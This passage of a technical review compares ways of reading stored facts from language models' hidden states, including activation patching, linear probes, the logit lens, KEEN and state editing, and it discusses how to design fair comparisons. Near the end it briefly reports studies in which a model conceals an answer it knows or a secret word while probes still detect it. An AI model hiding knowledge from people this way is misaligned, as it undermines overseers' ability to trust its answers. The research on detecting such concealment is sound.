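Two later studies tested patching on six of the factual relations, and its average score over the six varied widely. It was 52% in the original experiment with GPT-J, 32% in Pan and colleagues' test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 38% and 49% in Li and colleagues' two runs with Llama 3.1 8B.

These differences are large enough to reverse the comparison with the probe, which averaged 38% on the same relations in GPT-J. Patching scores 14 points higher than the probe in the original experiment but 6 points lower in Pan and colleagues' table. The second comparison is unfair because Pan and colleagues reused the GPT-J probe figures. The 32-point lead over the probe that they report for their trained decoder has the same problem.

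Li and colleagues also used fewer source passages per subject than the original study, and some passages in this dataset contain strong hints. One reads "Balearic islands. Paella is a characteristic", and the question is which country paella comes from. The hidden state at "Paella" can draw on the earlier mention of the Balearic Islands, which belong to Spain. This hint helps a probe as much as it helps patching, but it makes a correct answer weaker evidence that the model had stored the fact about paella.

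Other direct comparisons cover tasks besides reading an entity's attributes at the last token of its name. An adapter did slightly better than linear probes at finding entities that a prompt describes without naming. Activation Oracles trained on narrow tasks never beat simple probes.

### Forty people the probe had not seen

Li and colleagues' experiment with 200 invented people is closer to a controlled comparison, because all the methods read the same model. That model had learned facts about all 200 people, while the decoding models had learned about only 160. Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the same 160 and tested every method on the other 40.

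The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 40 people. The last column gives the share of answer tokens that the model under study got right when producing each attribute for the people it had learned about.

| Attribute | Patching | Trained decoder | Probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 18 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Food | 35 | 25 | 38 | 91 |
| Drink | 33 | 33 | 30 | 78 |
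| Music genre | 47 | 23 | 20 | 79 |
| Sport | 34 | 15 | 25 | 97 |
| Board game | 43 | 28 | 20 | 79 |

The probe and the trained decoder are practically tied. Of 240 answers (six attributes for each of 40 people), the probe got about 60 right and the decoder about 57. Patching averaged 35%, ten points more than the probe, but it had 32 attempts per state, and just four independent random guesses among ten values would reach 34%.

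A tie at this level could mean that both methods read the same weak signal or that neither read anything. To help decide which, we can ask what could predict the favourite sport of an invented person who wasn't in the probe's training data.

A trained probe may get some answers right only because it has learned which answers are common. If a quarter of the people like Zephyrball, a probe that always answers "Zephyrball" will be right 25% of the time. The comparison therefore needs to include, for each attribute, the score from always giving the most common value.

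A probe might also rely on people's names. Some of the invented people share part of a name, such as Thexyx Lexum and Thexyx Wyryx, so a probe could learn that "Thexyx" goes with a certain drink. But Li and colleagues assigned the attributes arbitrarily, so such a pattern would be an accident and would usually fail for new people.

The remaining possibility is that the model under study has put the sport itself into the state. Whether a probe can detect this in a new person depends on how the model stores facts. If the state at "Brixuna" only identifies Gravos Brixuna, and later layers look up his sport to answer a question about it, then training the probe on 160 other people doesn't help it predict his sport. If the state instead contains a component for Zephyrball that is the same for everyone who likes it, the probe can learn this component from some people and recognise it in others.

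Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, analyse storage of the second kind. In their account, the vector for a subject $s$ is approximately a sum of contributions from its attributes:

$$e_s \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} A_r\, u_{g_r(s)}$$

Here $g_r(s)$ is the attribute of $s$ for relation $r$, $u$ is the vector for that attribute, and $A_r$ is a matrix that keeps the contributions of different relations apart. The MLP then only has to select the part that matches the question. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact this way. For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the vectors need a length proportional to $R \log N$, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed amount to the length.

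They also trained small transformers on random facts and found that the learned vectors had approximately this structure. When they froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, the model could answer correctly on an entirely new set of facts. The MLP had therefore learned to select attributes rather than memorise which subject has which. This is strong evidence that training can produce states that a linear probe can read. But the subjects were single tokens, and the models were trained only on these facts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that similar structure might arise in the middle layers of real models when a name has several tokens.

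After fine-tuning on biographies of 200 invented people, Llama could supply nearly all of their sports when asked, but a probe of the hidden state at the name found only a quarter of them. The model may retrieve the sport only after reading the question, in which case the state at the name doesn't contain it. The probe may also have been too weak. It had about 16 examples per value and read only layer 15, and Li and colleagues ran the fitting algorithm for just five iterations. Neither explanation is needed for the country results, because the model had barely learned the countries.

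Patching and the trained decoder did no better with states from the model that had learned the facts (averaging 35% and 24%) than with states from an ordinary Llama that had never learned about these people (37% and 27%). The two experiments aren't perfectly matched, because the decoding model had learned different things about the people tested. Still, these scores are poor evidence that either method read the facts from the states. The probe is easier to interpret because its only other source of information is its 160 labelled examples.

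### What projection keeps

Vocabulary projection may seem to discard most of a hidden state, because it turns thousands of numbers into a short list of words. In fact the loss comes mainly from shortening the list. Let $z = W_U h$ be the scores of all the tokens, where $h$ is the normalised state. The unembedding matrix has many more rows than columns. If its columns are linearly independent, the state can be recovered exactly:

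$$h = (W_U^\top W_U)^{-1} W_U^\top z$$

A probe given every vocabulary score would therefore have the same information as a probe on the normalised state, but someone who reads only the top ten words has much less.

*What do your logits know?* measured how much information remains when a probe receives only some of the scores. It gave models that take both images and text a picture of simple objects and a question to answer in one word, such as whether the picture contained a blue cylinder. It then tested how accurately linear probes could recover properties of that object from different parts of the computation. The table gives the probes' accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent.

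| What the probe receives | Object's colour | Object's size |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 85 | 89 |
| Tuned-lens scores for variants of "yes" and "no", at every layer | 84 | 87 |
| Final scores of roughly 180 tokens | 85 | 84 |
| Final scores of roughly 36 tokens | 84 | 73 |
| Only the 20 highest final scores for each question | 48 | 67 |
| Final scores of "yes" and "no" | 14 | 56 |
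| Chance | 12 | 50 |

A probe given a few dozen token scores recovered the colour about as well as one given the full state, although the model was only choosing between "yes" and "no". The probe can learn that blue objects slightly raise the scores of some tokens and lower those of others, even if the word "blue" doesn't score highly. A person looking at the same list of tokens would find no mention of the colour. So when the logit lens fails to return an attribute, the scores may still contain it in a form that only a trained probe can use.

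These results don't carry over directly to stored facts. The colour and size came from the picture, and sometimes also from the question, while Michael Jordan's sport has to come from the weights. The probes also read the scores where the model answers instead of at a name. They needed many labels too. In tests on two of the properties, accuracy was above chance with 100 examples but levelled off only at about 5,000, far more than the 160 people in Li and colleagues' experiment.

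The model may never use information that a probe can find in so many places. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) similarly argues that high probe accuracy is often too easy to achieve when hidden states have many dimensions. In this view, success with the logit lens is more informative because the answer then lies along a direction that the model itself turns into words. This is an argument about interpretation, not an experimental comparison, but it fits the image results. A probe is better for testing whether information is present at all, and the lens is better for testing whether it is close to the form of an output.

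### A fairer comparison

A fair comparison would start with the same entities and source text for both methods. The text should be neutral, such as the name alone, so it doesn't give away the attribute. All passages about Michael Jordan, for example, should be in the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the probe could learn to recognise him. The test set also has to be large. An accuracy of 25% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 40 people, and about 1.4 with 1,000.

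Both methods should also read the same layers. Averaging over all source layers mixes good and bad ones, and choosing the best layer on the test set favours whichever method has more settings to try. The experimenter can instead use the training entities to choose the probe's layer and patching's source and target layers, then fix them for the test. Patching then also needs some labelled examples, but only to choose its two layers.

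The number of guesses is easiest to equalise by giving both methods the same list of candidates. For athletes, the experimenter would compare the probabilities that the patched model gives to "basketball", "baseball" and the other sports, and count only the highest. If free text is essential, the experimenter can estimate the accuracy for any number of guesses. When $c$ of $n$ texts contain the right answer, the chance that a random selection of $k$ texts includes at least one of them is

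$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of 32 texts name the right sport, the method scores 12.5% with one guess, 43% with four and 100% with 32. When the method gets $k$ guesses, the probe's $k$ highest-ranked attributes should count as its guesses.

For relations such as chief executives, the probe needs an open vocabulary. Instead of choosing a class, it can learn a linear map from the subject state $h_s$ to the unembedding vector of the attribute:

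$$\min_{A,\,c}\ \sum_{s} \left\lVert A h_s + c - W_U[a_s] \right\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert^2$$

The term with $\lambda$ discourages large entries in $A$, which limits overfitting. To read a new state, the experimenter computes $Ah + c$ and ranks every token in the vocabulary by its inner product with the result. Such a probe can return a name that never appeared in its training data. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted an open-vocabulary probe like this to pretrained models, and at the best layer it was right three to four times as often as a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The probe might still fail on chief executives, as the linear relational maps did, but that failure would be evidence about the hidden states, because the probe could have returned the right answer.

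Finally, both methods need a control with shuffled labels. Let $G_i$ be the set of answers that a method gives for entity $i$, and let $\pi$ reassign the correct attributes at random among the entities. The useful part of the score is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\left[a_i \in G_i\right] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}\left[a_{\pi(i)} \in G_i\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If patching produces the same four popular sports for every athlete and 40% of athletes play one of them, both terms are about 40% and the gain is zero. A probe that always answers "soccer" also has a gain of zero. The experimenter should average over many random reassignments and also retrain the probe on shuffled labels to measure how accurate it can become by fitting accidental patterns.

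Li and colleagues taught a model facts that suited each invented person's name, patched its hidden states, and scored the answers against both the correct attributes and attributes shuffled among the people. For favourite sports, patching scored 40% with the correct labels and 22% with the shuffled ones. For board games, it scored 42% and 27%. More than half of each score therefore required no connection between the person and the answer, and the model could have guessed some of the rest from the name.

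## Checking readouts against what the model says and does

If a readout measures what a model knows, it should help predict the model's behaviour. When the readout at the end of Michael Jordan's name is "basketball", the model should tend to answer questions about Jordan correctly, and editing the hidden state so that the readout becomes "baseball" should change the answer. Researchers have run both kinds of check. Readouts usually predict behaviour better than chance, but some of that success has little to do with individual facts.

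### Predicting a model's accuracy from a name

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, asked whether a subject state indicates how much a model knows about an entity. They wrote questions about 3,472 entities, 5.3 per entity on average, and measured the share that each model answered correctly:

$$y_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]$$

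Here $\hat{a}_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$ about entity $s$, and $a_i$ is the correct one. They then ran the model on "This document describes" followed by the name. Their probe, KEEN, averages the subject states from three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. It predicts $y_s$ by taking a weighted sum of the averaged state's entries and converting it to a number between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function.

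Gottesman and Geva also trained versions of KEEN on logit-lens scores instead of the hidden state. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy for entities left out of training. The last column uses the entity's Wikipedia page views.

| Model | Hidden state | All token scores | 50 token scores | Page views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
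| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The first two columns are almost identical for a mathematical reason. If $\theta$ holds the probe's weights and $h$ is the normalised state, then

$$\theta \cdot (W_U h) = (W_U^\top \theta)\cdot h$$

so a weighted sum of all the token scores is also a weighted sum of the state's entries. The result therefore doesn't show that words are an especially good format for reading knowledge. The 50-token version is easier to interpret, but it isn't training-free, because Gottesman and Geva chose the tokens by their weights in a trained probe.

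Those tokens suggest that the probe may detect what kind of entity a name refers to. Words for kinds of entity, such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie", raised the predicted accuracy, while numbers, abbreviations and word fragments often lowered it. Pythia 12B did better than average on a sample of politicians and football clubs, so a probe could make fairly good predictions by recognising that a name belongs to a politician, without detecting any particular fact about that person.

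A correlation of 0.64 also leaves about 59% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Raw page views are a weak baseline because a few entities have enormous counts. In a second task, predicting the accuracy of a model's biographies, using a logarithmic measure of popularity raised the baseline's correlation for Vicuna from 0.37 to 0.65, almost equal to KEEN's 0.66. KEEN did better than the baseline in the other comparisons. It also gave lower scores to entities about which the models more often declined to answer.

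In the most informative check, Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time. For the 20 entities they chose, accuracy rose by 0.16 on average and the KEEN score by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, but their scores hardly changed. For 85 of these other entities, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

Either the probe had missed a loss of knowledge, or the model still held the facts but no longer produced them. To find out, Gottesman and Geva copied the states of the name's tokens from an intermediate layer of the fine-tuned model into its second-to-last layer, bypassing the layers in between. Average accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level. The facts couldn't have come from another model, because the states and layers all belonged to the fine-tuned one. This is strong evidence that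 the later layers were suppressing the facts. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected the 85 entities for their stable scores.

### How much another model's states can predict

Some questions are hard for every model, so a probe can predict that a model will fail without detecting anything specific to that model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. On factual questions, the other model's states worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models.

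The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so signs that Gemma would fail were also signs that Llama would fail. When Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5%. The advantage appeared in all nine factual comparisons but not in mathematics. So hidden states contain information about a model's own recall, but much of a probe's success can come from the question. The corresponding test for KEEN would be to predict Pythia's accuracy from LLaMA's subject states.

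A readout can also predict whether an answer is correct by measuring the model's confidence. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to make this prediction from hidden states at the first token of the answer. For LLaMA 3 8B on trivia questions, logit lens features gave 78% accuracy and the hidden state from the best layer gave 76%. Always predicting that the answer was correct would give 70%. The logit lens features had an advantage because they covered every layer. The most useful ones were measures of uncertainty at the final layer, which don't identify any fact.

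### Answers that a model ranks first but never generates

KEEN estimates how many questions a model will get right, but not which ones. Gekhman and colleagues defined knowledge for individual questions in *Inside-Out*. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$ to question $q$. For a method $S$ that scores candidate answers, the degree of knowledge is

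$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Gekhman and colleagues use "external" for scores based on the model's token probabilities and "internal" for the linear probe's score.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The candidates were two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, and its probabilities ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. When asked whether each candidate was correct, it ranked five pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

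The full study used questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, because these are hard to guess. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They trained the probe on other questions that the model answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one. If they had included many questions that the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the topic rather than which answer was correct.

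The internal score's advantage averaged 40% but varied widely between models, at 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because asking it to judge a candidate answer worked nearly as well as the probe. So some knowledge that seems hidden when a model has to produce an answer can be drawn out with a yes-or-no question.

On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never generated it. The share falls to 7.2% when the count also requires the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because with 100 wrong candidates a random ranking would put the correct answer first about 1% of the time. The probe also couldn't have succeeded by favouring answers the model was likely to give, since the model was extremely unlikely to give these.

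Even when every list contained a correct answer, the probe's top choice was correct for only 32% of questions, compared with 21% for the model's ordinary answers.

The probe also receives both the question and a candidate answer, so the model may connect "Volvo Buses" to the B58 using information about the company. Success on the probe therefore doesn't show that anyone could read "Volvo Buses" from the hidden state at "B58" alone.

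### The gap on multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer among the options. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained linear probes to select the correct option from the hidden state just before the model answers. The table gives each model's accuracy and how many percentage points the probe gains over the model. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and BBQ-Age tests for stereotypes about age.

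| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age | 83.2 | +9.3 | 59.9 | +29.3 |
| Algorithmic reasoning | 51.0 | +4.4 | 45.1 | +5.5 |
| Humanities exams | 59.9 | +2.6 | 58.6 | +3.4 |
| Science and mathematics exams | 65.2 | +0.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |

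The gap almost disappears on most tests of knowledge. This fits with *Inside-Out*, because a model that can't produce "Volvo Buses" may still choose it from a list. Together, the two studies suggest that much of the difficulty is in producing the answer.

The large gains are harder to interpret as hidden knowledge. The correct option for about half of the BBQ questions is that the answer is undetermined. Llama chose that option in 13–27% of cases and the probes in 38–51%. The probes could have learned from their labels that this option is often right, which is information about the benchmark. A probe trained on TruthfulQA labels could similarly learn to prefer cautious statements. Park and colleagues found that their probes partly transferred to other tasks requiring similar skills, which suggests that they learned more than the quirks of one test.

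### Editing the state and asking again

Even a readout that predicts answers well may detect something the model doesn't use. A causal check changes the state and measures whether the answer follows. An early method for this is REMEDI, which Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, applied to GPT-J. To make the model treat John as an oboist, REMEDI averages the hidden states for "plays the oboe" into a vector $h_{\text{attr}}$, transforms it and adds it to John's state:

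$$h' = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make GPT-J more likely to continue the text in a way that fits the new attribute. On 5,000 new examples from CounterFact, GPT-J gave the new attribute a higher probability than the old one 98.2% of the time after the edit. It did so 80.2% of the time when the new fact was stated in the prompt instead.

The edits often changed more than the intended attribute. After an edit meant to change the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera, GPT-J described a composer born in Venice. REMEDI also changed the model's descriptions of entities more than stating the fact in the prompt did, scoring 24.8 on a measure of similarity before and after the change, compared with 40.5 for the prompt. Some of the extra change may be sensible inference, since opera has strong links to Italy, but it is unclear whether the edit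 changed one attribute or most of what the model represented about the person.

Hernandez, Li and Andreas also used the added vector, $W h_{\text{attr}} + b$, as a readout. If the state for London Bridge matched the vector for "located in Arizona" better than the one for "located in London", they predicted that GPT-J would answer wrongly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.26, while a probe trained to predict the model's own answers scored 0.43. So vectors that control the answer almost perfectly can be poor readouts of what the model already stores. The earlier layers may record facts in a different direction from the one the later layers respond to.

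An edit can also change a probe's output without changing the model's answer. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state are always (2, 2) for basketball players and (−2, −2) for baseball players. A probe might add them, while the model's later layers use only the first. Changing Jordan's state from (2, 2) to (2, −6) would then make the probe return "baseball" but leave the model's answer unchanged. Changing it to (−2, −2) would alter both, although only the change to the first number would affect the model's answer.

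It is therefore better to fix the readout first and then edit along its directions. Zahedi and colleagues did this by using the Jacobian lens to swap one US state for another, and the model usually gave the new state's capital. Such a test also needs a random edit of the same length, to check that not just any large disturbance changes the answer, and questions about unrelated facts, whose answers should stay the same.

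Park and colleagues used editing to close the multiple-choice gap. They trained a second probe to predict which option the model would choose, then moved the state until this probe's scores matched those of the first. If the columns of $K$ and $P$ hold the weights of the first and second probes, the smallest change that does this, leaving out constants, is

$$h' = h + P(P^\top P)^{-1}\left(K^\top h - P^\top h\right)$$

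The edit improved accuracy, which shows that the model can use the first probe's answer once that answer lies in the directions that govern the model's choice. The improvement doesn't show that the first probe measures what the model knows. If training had biased that probe towards "undetermined", the edit would give the model the same bias.

### When readout and answer agree or disagree

Comparing a readout with the model's answer gives four possible outcomes. The table takes Michael Jordan's sport as the fact.

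| Readout | Model's answer | Simplest interpretation | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | Basketball | The state contains the fact and the model uses it | The answer comes from another part of the network, or the readout supplies the fact itself |
| Basketball | Something else | The fact is present but the model fails to use it | The readout guesses from the name or recalls the fact itself |
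| Something else | Basketball | The readout misses the fact | Later layers add it, or the model guesses |
| Something else | Something else | The model lacks the fact | The question or source text fails to bring it out |

Agreement between a readout and the model's answers is weaker evidence when both are usually right. If each gave the correct answer 80% of the time, independently of the other, both would be right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so they would agree in 68%. A study should therefore report the readout's accuracy separately for questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong.

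Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, asked Llama-2-7B-chat for each fact in several wordings and kept the facts it got right with one wording and wrong with another. They then applied the logit lens at the end of the prompt. The correct answer's first token reached the top rank in an intermediate layer 78% of the time when the model answered correctly and 31% of the time when it answered incorrectly.

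The 31% are cases of the second outcome, and in some of them later layers suppressed the correct token. In most of the wrong answers, however, the correct token never ranked first. Jiang and colleagues gave the model the prompt "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", which it completed with "mathematics". For the prompt "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", the model produced a reply that this was unclear, and the lens gave "mathematics" a low probability throughout. The second result alone would suggest that the model lacks the fact. The lens read only the end of the prompt, so the state at Barrow's name may have contained the fact both times.

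Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tried to separate the second and fourth outcomes by producing each deliberately. The method gives the model a question with candidate answers and reads from its internal states which one it recognises. Across eight models, balanced accuracy was 0.70–0.87 on known items and 0.28–0.40 on unknown ones, with chance at 0.25. The signal stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, but fell to the level of unknown items after unlearning, a procedure meant to remove the knowledge. A readout that tracked only the model's output would have fallen in both cases.

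Recording only whether each method is right can also hide agreement. If the readout and the model both give "baseball", both are wrong about Jordan, but the readout has correctly predicted the model's answer. Faithfulness measures this agreement for relational maps. Such agreement suggests that the model has stored a false belief or a strong association. Two different wrong answers, such as "baseball" and "tennis", would suggest neither.

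### Does a fact count if the model never says it?

The best argument for counting such facts is that small changes can bring them out. In a 2026 paper with the same title as Ruscio and Thompson's, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues supplied only the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens, depending on the model. Without the cue, Llama-3.1 8B still corrected 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected when it reasoned before answering and had 16 attempts.

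The first token is a hint. Someone told that the 1900 Olympics were in a city beginning with "P" might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the correct first token with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and that the model had considered about equally likely. Four models continued the correct token with more confidence in 60–67% of cases, where chance is 50%. This preference is modest, but a hint alone wouldn't produce it.

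*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made a model reliably give correct answers it had seldom given before, by rewarding those answers whenever they appeared and without adding new facts. If a fact was already in the weights before this training, it seems arbitrary to say that the model acquired the knowledge only when it began to answer correctly. A model that has learned to conceal a secret word also has knowledge that its answers don't show, since it still has to represent the word.

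The first objection is that the researchers in the cueing experiment already knew which token to supply. When they had Llama-3.1 8B search over 36 possible first characters, the gain was small, although two-thirds of the questions had a correct candidate. The model was usually more confident in its own wrong start than in the correct one. If "basketball", "baseball" and "tennis" can all be read from a state and nothing in the model favours the right one, the knowledge comes from the researcher who picks "basketball".

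A successful readout may also reflect association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* concludes that hidden states mainly indicate whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether the result is true. A probe could find "Pakistan" in the state for Mohammad Aziz because the name suggests it. If the model never uses that association to answer a question or make an inference, calling it knowledge adds little to saying that it can be read out.

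The two sides disagree less about facts that the model produces after a change that carries no information about the answer, such as rewording the question or adding the same vector for every question. Such a change can't have supplied the fact, so it is reasonable to count the fact as stored knowledge even if the model's first answer was wrong. A cue reveals part of the answer, and a probe that scores candidate answers is given the whole answer, so both need comparisons with equally plausible wrong answers.

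The answers in *Inside-Out* that never appeared in 1,000 samples remain the hardest case. Reinforcement learning of the kind in *Beyond Reasoning* needs the correct answer to appear occasionally, so it may have nothing to reward here. Someone who wants the model to answer questions can treat these facts as unknown, but someone trying to remove private information from it can't, because a later change to the model might make it produce them.
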